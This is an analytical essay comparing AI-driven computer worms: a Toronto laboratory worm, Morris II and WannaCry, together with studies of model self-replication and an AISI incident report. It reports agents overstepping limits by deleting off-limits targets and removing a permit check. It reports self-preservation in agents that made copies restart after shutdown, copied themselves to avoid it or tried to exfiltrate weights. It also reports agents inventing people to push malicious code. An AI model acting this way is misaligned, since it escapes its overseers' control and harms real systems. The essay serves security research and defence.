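The researchers used an open-weight model published in 2025, without any extra training. It fitted on a single GPU (graphics processing unit), the type of chip that does most of a language model's calculations, but the GPU needed 80 gigabytes of memory, which is the sort found in data centres and expensive workstations. Live Science's description of it as a model that can run on normal computers is therefore misleading. The small devices in the test could not run it, though Anthropic has since warned that small models may be only months away from copying themselves between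 gadgets, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026).

The team had 30 GPUs for all 15 runs, too few to put real ones in the test machines. In the main runs, every copy of the worm therefore used models running on the laboratory's equipment. The researchers tested separately whether the worm could set up its model on a machine it had taken over.

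### How far it spread

In an average run, the worm took control of 23.1 of the 33 machines and had copies running on 20.4 of them.

| Task | Machines per run, on average | Share of the 33 machines | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the weakness | 31.3 | 95% | 82% of attempts |
| Gain administrator control | 23.1 | 70% | 44% of attempts |
| Start a copy | 20.4 | 62% | 88% of controlled machines |

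The 15 runs reached 5.1 generations on average, and two reached seven, the maximum. In one run that the researchers describe in more detail, the worm took over 27 machines in five generations. Later generations show that the copies worked as well as the original and could make further copies. The Toronto worm copied its own program files, which does not normally introduce errors, whereas the text of Morris II could change each time it spread.

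The worm controlled 23.1 of the network's 33 machines, or 70%, but Guan and colleagues mistakenly state that it exploited 73.8% of the network. They got that figure by dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the number of machines whose weakness the worm had identified. Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, repeated the error in Fortune, writing that the worm broke into nearly three-quarters of the machines on the network. The difference is small and doesn't affect the main finding.

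Goldman also wrote that the worm set up a permanent presence on nearly two-thirds of the machines. The share is about right, since 62% had a running copy, but "permanent" is wrong because the researchers deliberately left out features meant to help the worm survive removal. Live Science correctly reported that the worm had copied itself across 62% of the network.

The figures for control and copying are fairly reliable. The worm could alter its own code, so the researchers did not trust its records alone. They also inspected the machines from outside to check whether copies were running and whether the worm had administrator control. The figure for identified weaknesses is less reliable because a second language model judged whether the worm's written guess matched the weakness the researchers had planted.

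A set-up error also made one machine impossible to break into in 10 of the 15 runs. Leaving that machine out of those runs would raise the share of machines controlled from 70% to about 71%.

### Why most attempts failed and most machines still fell

The worm usually recognised a machine's weakness and, once it had control, usually managed to start a copy. Using the weakness to gain control was the hard step. In 66% of the failures at that step, the worm chose a suitable attack but made a mistake in carrying it out, such as a misplaced quotation mark or a wrong setting. In another 25%, it was looking for the right kind of weakness but could not find exactly where it was. When the worm failed to recognise the weakness at all, it had often inferred a flaw that did not exist or concentrated on an ordinary service that had no flaw.

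These results fit a comment by Dan Lahav, head of the AI security company Irregular, in a New York Times article that The Star republished. He said that AI systems tend to be "unpredictable and clumsy" and that their odd behaviour can set off security defences. Guan and colleagues expect this kind of failure to become less common as models get better at writing code. That seems likely, since coding is one of the skills that have improved most in models since 2025.

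The 44% success rate appears to cover only attempts in which the worm had already identified the right weakness, although the researchers describe it as the rate over all attempts. Their results for individual machines add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. That is close to the 36% expected if the worm identified the right weakness in 82% of attempts and succeeded in 44% of those.

Either rate is high enough for a worm that can keep trying. When one copy gives up on a machine, another can attack it later with a different plan. If each attempt has a 44% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of three succeeds about 82% of the time (1 − 0.56³). With a 34% chance per attempt, the figure is about 71%.

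The attempts were clearly not independent, however. The worm took control of one Linux machine in all 15 attempts, but of another in only one of 54, an average of between three and four attempts per run. If the attempts had been independent, with a 44% success rate, the second machine would have fallen in about 13 of the 15 runs instead of one. The worm made 222 attempts on the four most resistant machines, more than a fifth of the total, and only 10 succeeded.

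One likely reason is that every copy used the same model, so the next copy would tend to fail at the same tasks. A failed attack can also break a program on the target, so that even a correct attack won't work afterwards. But earlier attempts sometimes helped later ones, because copies shared the passwords they found. A machine that had resisted several attacks could be broken into quickly once another copy had found its password elsewhere. The 82% shows why repeated attempts help, but it would be a poor prediction for any particular machine.

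The worm gained control in 55% of its attempts on the small devices, 33% on Linux machines and 22% on Windows machines. The researchers suggest that models have seen less material on controlling Windows by typed commands, since most people use its windows and menus. But the test had only four Windows machines and four small devices, so one or two unusually easy or difficult machines could account for much of the difference.

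### Flaws published after the model's training

A language model has no information about a software flaw discovered after its training unless someone provides it. To test whether this would limit the worm, the researchers gave three of the 33 machines flaws that had become public in April and May 2026. The worm gained administrator control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%) on those three machines, compared with 296 of 929 attempts (32%) on the other 30.

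The worm did better with flaws that weren't in its model's training data, probably because the researchers had given it access to published information about them. For two of the flaws, a single document with publicly available instructions was enough, and the worm succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts. For the third, it succeeded in 13 of 27. The test therefore measured how well a small model can follow recent instructions, which is much easier than discovering a flaw. Even so, defenders can't assume that an old model will be unable to exploit new flaws.

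The test network had no internet connection, so the worm searched material that the researchers had stored for it. Goldman wrote incorrectly that the researchers had shown the worm reading new security advisories online in real time. In its announcement, the University of Toronto described reading advisories online only as something the worm could do if it gained internet access. The university also said that the prototype, unlike Mythos, does not find unknown flaws.

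Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a non-profit that works on AI security, nevertheless told Goldman that the result was "bigger than Mythos" because even small, freely available models are now good enough to run a worm. Guan and colleagues similarly point out that most real attacks use known flaws, unpatched systems and poor settings, so an attacker does not need a model that can discover anything new. Mythos can find previously unknown weaknesses, so the two are hard to rank directly, but McGraw is right that access matters, since Anthropic can at least decide who uses Mythos.

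### Keeping the worm in the laboratory

The researchers expected the worm to gain full control of the virtual machines, since that was its task. It could then have tampered with any safeguard inside them, so the researchers placed the essential ones on the servers that ran the machines. A firewall blocked all traffic they had not specifically allowed. When the worm tried to download software, it received stored copies from a stand-in for the internet. Another block stopped the servers themselves from making outside connections. The worm's program also needed a permit to start, which reduced the risk that a researcher would accidentally launch it on an ordinary laptop. Monitoring software checked these protections throughout and restored any that stopped working.

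The worm's behaviour showed why this was sensible. Its code included a list of machines it was not allowed to attack, and more than once the agent found the list and deleted its next target from it. A bug in the permit check also stopped new copies from starting on certain systems. Several times, the agent read the error message, found the code responsible, deleted the check and tried again. In two runs, it set a copy to restart automatically if someone shut it down.

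The researchers had not asked for any of this. In each case, the agent was removing an obstacle to the job it had been given or making a copy more durable. An agent can disable a safeguard for these reasons without wanting to escape. Only the protections outside this agent's reach held.

The worm spread fastest in one run because the researchers had accidentally packaged it with a file containing administrator passwords for the test network. It found the passwords and shared them among its copies. After 80 hours, the researchers shut the copies down by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and spread through the network a second time. They left this run out of their results.

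The researchers also found a minor gap in the firewall when they reviewed the containment afterwards. It could have let an infected machine send one-way messages to a few of the laboratory's own services, but it did not open a route to the internet. They recommend that independent experts review the containment of such experiments separately from the science, which would be a useful check on a team's confidence in its own precautions. The need for such a check became clearer the following month, when OpenAI agents broke out of their test network.

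In the AFP interview that eNCA published, Papernot recommended that developers keep new AI models disconnected from the internet until they understand how the models behave. He also called for an international body to set standards for training and containing the models.

### What the researchers published and what they withheld

The public paper omits the model's name and many details of the harness, including some of its tools. According to the University of Toronto, the researchers shared their findings with Canada's science, security and defence bodies before publishing and asked for advice on how to release them. Some of the funding for the work came from a grant programme run in partnership with Defence Research and Development Canada, a government research agency.

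Cohen and colleagues had reported their findings on Morris II to Google and OpenAI, whose models they had tested. The Toronto team had no equivalent company to go to, because the documented software flaws were already public and the maker of an open-weight model cannot change the copies that people have downloaded. It made more sense to warn the public bodies that would have to prepare for such a worm.

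Papernot argued that the work should be published because others were already developing similar worms behind closed doors, and researchers, policymakers and the public needed time to protect themselves. Hutchins agreed, telling Live Science that studying a real threat under controlled conditions before criminals build it is exactly what universities should do. Even without the instructions, criminals can learn from the paper that the idea works, but the added risk is probably modest. The Star reported that security experts were not surprised that AI could tailor attacks, and according to the University of Toronto, building such a worm still takes technical expertise.

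Because of this secrecy, outsiders can't repeat the experiment from the public paper, so the results come from one team alone. The paper doesn't name the model, so it is also hard to judge how much better the worm would do with a newer one. The team is arranging through the university to share more of its material with vetted researchers under agreed conditions, which would let them check the results without making the details public.

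Papernot later also told AFP, in the interview that eNCA carried, that AI companies should have to report security incidents, because outsiders currently learn only what the companies choose to release. Without that information, he said, academics have to spend time working out what a threat looks like before they can start on countermeasures.

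## Autonomy: which decisions each worm makes

Press reports tend to call a worm autonomous if nobody has to operate it after its release. Fortune, for instance, wrote that the Toronto worm had spread "with no human involvement", and Guan and colleagues made this a condition of their experiment. The 1988 worm also needed no operator after its release.

Morris II is harder to classify. It spreads only when an assistant drafts or answers an email. In the revised experiments of Cohen and colleagues, a person acts at every hop, but that person is a victim handling their email. If the assistant answers email by itself, nobody has to act. On a strict reading of the definition, then, whether Morris II is autonomous depends on how each office has set up its email.

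The share of the work a machine does is also a weak measure of its autonomy. Guan and colleagues cite a spying operation, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, in which a jailbroken AI coding agent carried out 80–90% of the attack. People stepped in at only four to six points in each campaign, but they made the critical decisions at those points.

### Five decisions

To compare the worms' autonomy, it is useful to ask who makes each decision needed to spread. A decision is the worm's own if the author did not make it before release and the victim does not make it afterwards.

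| Decision | 1988 worm | Morris II | Toronto worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to attack | Any machine it can find | Whoever the user or the assistant writes to | The agent picks from the machines it has found |
| How to get in | A fixed list of methods | A fixed text | The model proposes an attack for each machine |
| What to do after a failure | Try the next method | Nothing; the text stays in the store | The model proposes something else, within limits that the harness sets |
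| What to do on arrival | Start a copy | Carry out the attacker's fixed instructions | Start a copy and fix whatever stops it running |
| Whether to change its own code | No | No, though copying errors can alter the text | Nobody told it to, but it sometimes did |

Morris II makes almost none of these decisions. The attacker sets the text and the harmful task, and the victim's side determines who receives the next copy. Even in the 2024 test of the image worm, the model that chose the recipients was the victim's own assistant.

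In Morris II, the model alone selects which private details to put in the email. That choice could be counted as the worm's, since the model is following the attacker's text. But the model has no influence on where the worm goes next or how it gets in. Guan and colleagues describe the model in such attacks as mainly the environment or the target, "not the worm's autonomous attack engine", which seems right for Morris II.

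Morris II would be no more autonomous if an AI had written its text, because the text would still be fixed once someone had sent it. AI models can write such text. OpenAI's attack model, for example, came up with the self-replicating injections that Cross reported.

The Toronto worm made many more decisions than Morris II, of which its choice of targets was the least interesting. It had to find the machines itself, but it had little reason to prefer one to another because its goal was to take over as many as possible. The order could vary from run to run, but the intended targets always included every machine on the network except those the researchers had put on an off-limits list. More than once, the agent deleted its next target from that list.

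The June 2026 worm decided for itself how to break in, especially on machines where it had no published exploit to adapt. It succeeded about as often on those machines (55% of attempts, averaged over machines) as on machines with documented flaws (52%). If it had only been replaying known attacks, it should have done much worse on the machines without a published exploit.

When the agent changed its own code, it was removing obstacles or keeping a copy running, not redesigning itself. The worm's design did not depend on such changes.

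### What people had decided in advance

People made many of the Toronto worm's decisions before it started. They set the goal, built the harness and supplied the reference material on known flaws. The harness, which was ordinary software, fixed the order of the stages, checked that the worm had finished each one before it began the next, and made the model abandon an approach that kept failing. The model then worked out what to try instead.

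The doubt is most serious for copying, the step that defines a worm. The researchers packaged the routine parts of copying into ready-made tools because the model kept getting them wrong. A sceptic could fairly say that the researchers had solved replication themselves and left the model only to trigger it.

Guan and colleagues reply that the tools changed the model's job but did not remove it. Operating systems differ too much for any installer to work everywhere, so the model still had to deal with refused permissions, missing or mismatched software and blocked connections. For example, the tools could not handle the faulty permit check, and the agent got past it by itself.

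The reply is convincing but limited. A count of how often the model had to troubleshoot would strengthen it, because the worm's 88% success rate at this step includes both copies that the tools could have made alone and copies that needed troubleshooting.

The attacks raise a similar doubt, because a conventional program that tries a large library of exploits one after another might look much like the Toronto worm from the outside. Guan and colleagues accept that such programs exist, but argue that they don't generally interpret ambiguous evidence or build a new attack from what they have just learned. The results on machines without a published exploit support this argument.

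The Toronto worm was still autonomous within these limits. It made many decisions about how to reach its goal, much as a delivery driver on a company schedule decides how to get round a closed road. It did not choose that goal, and it copied itself because the researchers had told it to.

### Can a model copy itself?

A model that copied itself without being instructed to would be a different kind of problem, even if it used the same techniques. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI worms that people deliberately release from "rogue" agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. It also distinguishes capability (whether a model can copy itself if it tries) from propensity (whether it tries). Most of the evidence is about capability.

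One of the broadest tests of self-replication comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of the model's weights, setting up a copy on another computer, and keeping it running there. It tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, but on only nine with the hardest versions of the tasks.

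Those scores counted a task as solved if any one of ten attempts worked. This is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has about an even chance of solving a task in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). The models also struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the five models posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time.

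RepliBench tests the parts of self-replication separately, and no test covers the whole process. AISI says that a model that fails some of the tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but that passing all of them would not prove that it can. Some of the tasks matter less for a worm, because it breaks into computers instead of renting them and so doesn't have to get past a bank's or cloud company's identity checks.

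Scores have risen quickly since. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. They were still much better at obtaining money and computing power than at setting up copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested self-replication from start to finish in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. Working at Fudan University in Shanghai, they connected 32 models, most of them openly available, to a simple general-purpose harness. They told each model to replicate itself, without explaining how, and gave it ten trials. A trial succeeded if a separate copy of both the model and its harness was running and answering requests at the end. Eleven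 of the 32 models succeeded at least once.

Larger models succeeded more often at copying themselves, from 10% of trials for a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 70% for one with 123 billion. The 10% figure comes from one success in ten trials, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. More importantly, the models already had access to the computer they copied themselves to, so the experiment tested whether they could install themselves, not whether they could break in.

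WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* reported these results again in August 2026. They cover the same 32 models, all released by January 2025, though the article could give the impression of a new study. In the paper, 11 of the models copied themselves after being explicitly instructed to replicate, and avoiding shutdown was a separate experiment. WIRED instead wrote that the 11 copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". The difference matters because a model that copies itself to avoid being shut down has at least chosen copying as the means.

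### Breaking in and copying together

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested break-in and copying together. Their agent had to break into a web server that had one planted flaw, obtain a login, and install a working copy of a model and its harness there. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of a Qwen model instead. This is not strictly self-replication, but it measures the skills that self-replication needs.

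| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Share of all runs | Share without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 27% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 72% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 15% | 33% |

The paper's headline rates exclude runs in which the model refused. That is reasonable for measuring ability, and someone who controls an open-weight model can train it not to refuse. But for a worm running an unmodified model, a refusal has the same effect as a failure, and Qwen3.5-122B refused in well over half of its runs.

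The jump between model generations is large. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, and Opus 4.6 followed only nine months later, in February 2026. Open-weight models have kept improving too. According to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in Anthropic's simplified tests.

Air and colleagues also showed that copies could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, using a different flaw each time. The chain of three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. They report only one such chain and give no success rate. In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rates for the first, second and third copies were 19%, 9% and 6%. With a single attempt at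 each stage, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001), so repeated attempts would matter as much here as they did in Toronto.

The study helps address the doubt about the Toronto worm's copying tools, because its agents used general-purpose coding harnesses with nothing built specially for replication. Once they had control of a server, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 9 of 30 cases, Qwen3.6-27B in 16 of 28, and Opus 4.6 in 29 of 35 (83%). Purpose-built tools evidently help weaker models a lot, but a strong model can nearly match the Toronto worm's 88% without them. Opus 4.6 also had the harder job, since it had to install a whole model and not just the worm's program. Some agents downloaded the model from a public website instead of copying it across, which nobody had suggested to them.

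These agents had less freedom to choose targets than the Toronto worm. The instructions named the server to attack, and each server had no defences and one flaw that was fairly easy to exploit. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle outside a laboratory.

AI companies have given self-replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy originally made it a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2024 version downgraded it and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects whether a model can be released. These changes fit poorly with the rise in models' measured ability to self-replicate, though a company could reasonably argue that the ability is less worrying in a model that never tries to use it.

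### Do models try without being told?

Models have tried to copy themselves when an experiment gave them a reason to. Pan and colleagues gave some systems an unrelated task and let them discover that a person intended to shut them down. In some trials, the system copied itself to another machine, although nobody had told it to. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to get its own weights out in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

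These results show what a model may do under pressure that researchers designed. They don't show how often a model would copy itself during ordinary work. AISI said in its December 2025 report that there was not yet evidence of models attempting to self-replicate spontaneously. The government went further in its announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, saying that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

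The broader statement no longer holds. In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* described a hacking exercise that AISI had run 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for the code's approval. A human maintainer rejected the code.

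The narrower finding about self-replication still appears to stand. AISI's account mentions no agent that copied itself or tried to, and none that tried to break out of the test environment. The closest case to self-replication was an agent that left public messages explaining how other agents working on the same challenge could reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these messages, which passed information from one run to the next without transferring the model or its harness.

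The incident still makes the finding less reassuring than it was in 2025. AISI attributes the agents' behaviour to persistence with their assigned task, which is also the most likely reason the Toronto worm edited its own code. An agent could copy itself for the same reason, if that looked like a way to finish the task. However, the conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access, the developers' misuse filters were off, and a faulty instruction in some runs led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

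## Cost: who pays for the attack

Besides its marginal cost, a worm has a fixed cost, which doesn't depend on how many machines it infects. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) calculate the value of an attack to criminals who attack for money as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it. If the exploit costs $100,000 and each victim yields $5, the attacker needs 20,000 victims to break even, and more if there is a marginal cost to subtract from the $5.

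### Infections were cheap before AI

WannaCry used an exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA), so the worm's makers paid nothing for it. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that the exploit had cost the NSA roughly $100,000 to $1 million. They estimate that the rest of the work on WannaCry took 3 to 25 person-months, based on assumptions they call subjective. The worm infected more than 300,000 machines, according to The Star. Even at $1 million, the exploit would have cost about $3 per machine, and each additional infection cost the attackers almost nothing.

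*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* calls an attack scalable if its cost hardly depends on how many people it hits. Morris II is scalable because the attacker sends only one email and the victims' assistants spread it from there. The assistants would have drafted their emails anyway, so the worm adds only the cost of reading and writing some extra text, which the assistant's provider or its customer pays. In the experiments, Cohen and colleagues paid because the assistants ran on their account. The attacker's fixed cost is also low, since it covers only writing a message, though finding wording that works on newer models may take more effort than it did in 2024.

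### What a tailored attack used to cost

Scalable attacks were cheap because every victim got the same one. A targeted attack pays only when the victim is worth much more than average, and few people are. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose password is his dog's name. Knowing the name may open the occasional account, but finding out the dogs' names for a million customers would cost far more than the information is worth. Carlini and colleagues describe this as a choice attackers had to make between going deep on a few victims and going wide across many.

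Earlier worms could spread at a marginal cost near zero, but only by repeating the same attack. Tailoring an attack to each machine took a human expert. Guan and colleagues argue that an AI-driven worm removes this trade-off because it can work out a separate attack for each machine without an expert.

AI had already made tailored attacks cheaper for people who paid for the computing. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared AI agents with ten professional penetration testers as they searched a university's live network for weaknesses. The cheaper version of the study's own agent cost $18.21 an hour in model fees and did better than half of the testers. A stronger version cost $59 an hour. The average American tester's salary of $125,034 comes to about $60 an hour, so the stronger version saved almost nothing on wages, at least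 at 2025 prices.

A single attempt can cost even less. AISI reports that runs of its hacking tests cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. These runs could use up to 50 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. But each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so hard targets quickly become expensive for anyone who pays by the token.

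Tailoring can also cost more than it brings in. Carlini and colleagues searched the Enron emails, which Cohen and colleagues also used, for passwords and other secrets. A conventional tool processed the whole archive for $1.50 and found about 300 passwords. A language model found twice as many, with fewer false alarms, but cost $60 to $100. Carlini and colleagues concluded in 2025 that some attacks they had tried were still too expensive to use widely.

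An attacker can avoid the fees by running an open-weight model. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), which describes extortion software run by a language model, puts the cost at about $0.70 per attack with a commercial model and suggests that smaller open-weight models could reduce it to zero. The zero estimate excludes hardware and electricity, which the victim pays for in the Toronto worm's design.

### Is the marginal cost really zero?

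Guan and colleagues say that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the worm runs on stolen computing power. In the University of Toronto's announcement, Papernot said "nearly zero", which is a more cautious claim. Either claim holds only if the model runs on captured machines, enough of those machines have a suitable GPU, and the worm keeps going without anyone maintaining it.

The main experiment did not test whether the worm could get the computing it needed from captured GPUs. Five of the 33 machines counted as GPU machines, but none contained a GPU. The laboratory's shared pool gave each run about two GPUs' worth of computing, enough for roughly ten requests at a time, and the laboratory paid for all of it.

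In a separate test, the researchers attached real GPUs to the five machines and gave the agent administrator passwords, so it had to copy itself but not break in. In 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%), it installed the model, got it running and started a copy of the worm to use it. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 80%. Copies that could rely on a model elsewhere succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts (93.8%). Guan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the extra work of setting up a model, and expect better software to close much of it.

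These figures allow a rough check on the main experiment. If the worm took over 70% of GPU machines, as it did of machines in general, and got its model running on 69% of those, it would have two or three of the five GPU machines, about as much computing as each run actually had. But the pool in the experiment was available from the first minute, whereas a real worm would have to capture its GPUs one at a time and might have to wait for them. Guan and colleagues accept that their spreading times may be optimistic for this reason.

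The team has therefore shown that a worm can spread and that a worm can install its own model, but not that one worm can do both over several generations. Air and colleagues came closer in May 2026, when they reported a chain of three copies that each included a working model. However, this was a single chain, on servers the researchers had prepared.

It is harder to say how often a worm would find a suitable GPU. The researchers chose the 15% share in the test network. To show that such GPUs are common, they divide four years of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, about $472 billion, by a price of $25,000 to $40,000 per chip. They report a result of 15 to 20 million chips, although the higher price gives just under 12 million. Even the lower figure is large, but many of these chips are in the data centres of cloud and AI companies rather than on office networks. An office without a suitable GPU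 could still be attacked, because the worm could use one it had captured elsewhere. The experiment's scenario starts with GPUs that the worm is assumed to have taken over outside the company.

The worm needed no maintenance during its seven-day runs, but nobody was trying to remove it. Outside the laboratory, owners would wipe infected machines and take their GPUs back, so an attacker who wanted the worm to last would probably have to keep updating it. Even a simple worm like WannaCry can need repairs. Its makers accidentally left a kill switch in the code, which stopped the attack after seven hours. An attacker who wants money also has to collect it from the victims. The claim of zero marginal cost therefore fits a vandal who releases the worm and walks away better than a criminal business.

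Stolen computing may also save the attacker less than a cost of "zero" suggests. Thirty GPUs running for seven days provide 5,040 GPU-hours, or 336 for each of the 15 runs. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, a run would cost at most about $670, or $33 for each machine on which the worm started a copy. That would pay a penetration tester earning $60 an hour for about half an hour of work. Most of the saving thus comes from replacing the expert, and an attacker who rented GPUs would still get much of it. Halstead and Righetti assume that even a hobbyist hacker may have up to $1,000 to spend on an attack, so the computing cost would not stop many people. Free computing matters most for machines that are barely worth attacking, such as a printer that holds no data.

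### What "cheap" means in the press

Live Science called the worm cheap in its headline. Gizmodo's *‘A Fundamentally New Threat’* wrote of a "disconcertingly low cost" and of taking over a network "at almost no cost". Neither gave an amount. Both descriptions are fair for the model, which is free to download, and for the marginal cost if the worm can steal its computing power, but neither covers the cost of building such a worm.

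Nobody appears to have published a figure for the cost of developing the June 2026 worm. The University of Toronto said that highly skilled hackers would not need "deep pockets", but the skill is expensive. The paper has six authors, four of whom contributed equally, and they divided up the work on the harness, the test network and the analysis. Besides the 30 GPUs, they had funding from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian grant programme. No suitable test network existed, so they built one, along with the system that kept the worm inside it.

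The team's budget would be a poor guide to a criminal's costs. A criminal could skip the 15 runs, the measurements and the containment, but would need a worm that works on networks with active defences, which the researchers did not try to build.

The fixed cost has also shifted from developing the exploit to building the harness. Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle to another WannaCry is the need for an exploit that works on very common software without any action by the user. The Toronto worm doesn't need such an exploit, because it looks for known flaws and careless settings on each machine.

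A leak of the harness could spare the next attacker most of that work, as the leak of the NSA's exploits did for the makers of WannaCry and NotPetya. This is a good reason for the Toronto team to keep its code private. But a leak would not make all attackers equally capable. Halstead and Righetti point out that state hackers made both worms, although anyone could get the leaked exploits, and that WannaCry's code was still full of errors.

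### Paying in time

The Toronto worm makes hundreds of model calls for each target, whereas WannaCry reused one exploit. If the GPUs were busy throughout, each of the 996 attempts took about five GPU-hours. Roughly two in three attempts failed.

Carlini and colleagues argue that failures matter little in attacks on this scale, because an attacker who fails 10% of the time loses only 10% of the value. On stolen GPUs, a failed attempt costs the attacker no money, but it occupies a GPU that other copies could have used. This helps explain why the worm took days to spread, and the delay gives defenders more time to notice it. Faster chips and more efficient models would shorten the delay.

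More computing can also make up for a lack of skill. In a simulated attack on a company network, AISI found that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no particular expertise. A worm with plenty of captured GPUs could use that many tokens on each machine, while one with only two or three GPUs could do so only by delaying its attacks on other machines.

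### Who bears the costs

| Cost | WannaCry | Morris II | Toronto worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the worm | The NSA for the exploit, the attackers for the rest | The attacker, who writes a message | The attacker, who needs skilled developers |
| Computing for each infection | Almost none | The assistant's provider or its customer | Owners of captured GPUs; in the main runs, the laboratory |
| Harm and repairs | Owners of infected machines, and their customers and suppliers | People whose private details leak, and whoever has to clean the mailboxes | Owners of infected machines, and anyone who depends on them |

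The harm usually far exceeds what the attacker spends. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage, including losses at businesses it had not infected. That is over $3,000 per infected machine, about a thousand times the exploit's cost of $3 per machine. A victim of the Toronto worm could also lose the use of an expensive GPU and would pay for the electricity the worm used to attack others.

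With Morris II, the provider has a reason to act, because it runs the model and its customers can complain or leave. No AI company is in that position with the Toronto worm, so the owners of the machines have to protect them. They can hire testers or run their own AI agents, but they have to pay for the computing. The cheaper agent in the university contest cost $291 for 16 hours, which is not much for a company with valuable data. The owner of an insecure printer has less reason to spend that, since the worm may do most of its damage to other machines it attacks from the printer.

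## Reach: which machines, how many and how fast

### What each worm can infect

The 1988 worm ran only on Sun 3 and VAX computers. Morris II is similarly limited by the email software people use. A copy that arrives in a mailbox without a susceptible AI assistant stops there unless the owner forwards it by hand. The worm therefore needs groups of people who all have such an assistant and write to one another.

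Nobody appears to have published a count of email assistants susceptible to Morris II. Zhang and colleagues reported at least 40,000 OpenClaw installations, which are possible hosts for AgentWorm but not for Morris II.

The Toronto worm can attack a much wider range of machines. It needs a machine it can reach over the network, with a weakness it can exploit, and the operating system matters much less than it did in 1988. Guan and colleagues tested it on machines running five families of Linux and three versions of Windows Server, the oldest being Windows Server 2008 R2.

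Reaching the machine may be the harder condition. Each run began with the worm already on a computer inside the company's network, so the experiment tested how it spreads within one organisation, not how it would get in from outside or move on to another company. Air and colleagues reported a chain of copies that crossed borders, but only between prepared servers.

### Why 20% and 61.8% cannot be compared

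The best-known result for Morris II is 20%, the chance that one email both copies the worm and leaks data. For the Toronto worm it is 61.8%, the share of 33 machines that the worm had reached after a week of repeated attempts. These figures measure different things, so they don't mean the Toronto worm is three times as infectious. If the researchers had stopped after five days, the Toronto figure would have been about 50%.

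The closest Toronto equivalent of the 20% is the share of attempts that ended with a running copy, about 31%. The 15 runs averaged 20.4 copies each, for a total of 306 copies from 996 attempts. The comparison is still poor, because an attempt could take hours of GPU time, while an assistant drafts an email in seconds.

Morris II has no figure comparable to the 61.8%. The researchers fixed the route of the 20-hop test in advance, so the test could not show how many of the 20 employees the worm would have reached by itself.

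### When a worm dies out

A worm's spread depends heavily on density, the share of people or machines it encounters that it could infect. Suppose each infected user sends one email to each of ten people who don't yet have the worm, and each email has a 0.2 chance of infecting a susceptible recipient. If every recipient is susceptible, each infected user infects two others on average (10 × 0.2). Those two infect four, and the tenth hop adds about a thousand.

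If only one recipient in twenty is susceptible, the average falls to 0.1 (10 × 0.2 × 0.05), even though the message and the model are the same. Ten infected users would then infect one more person in total, and the worm would soon die out. At ten emails per infected user, the worm keeps growing only if more than half of the recipients are susceptible.

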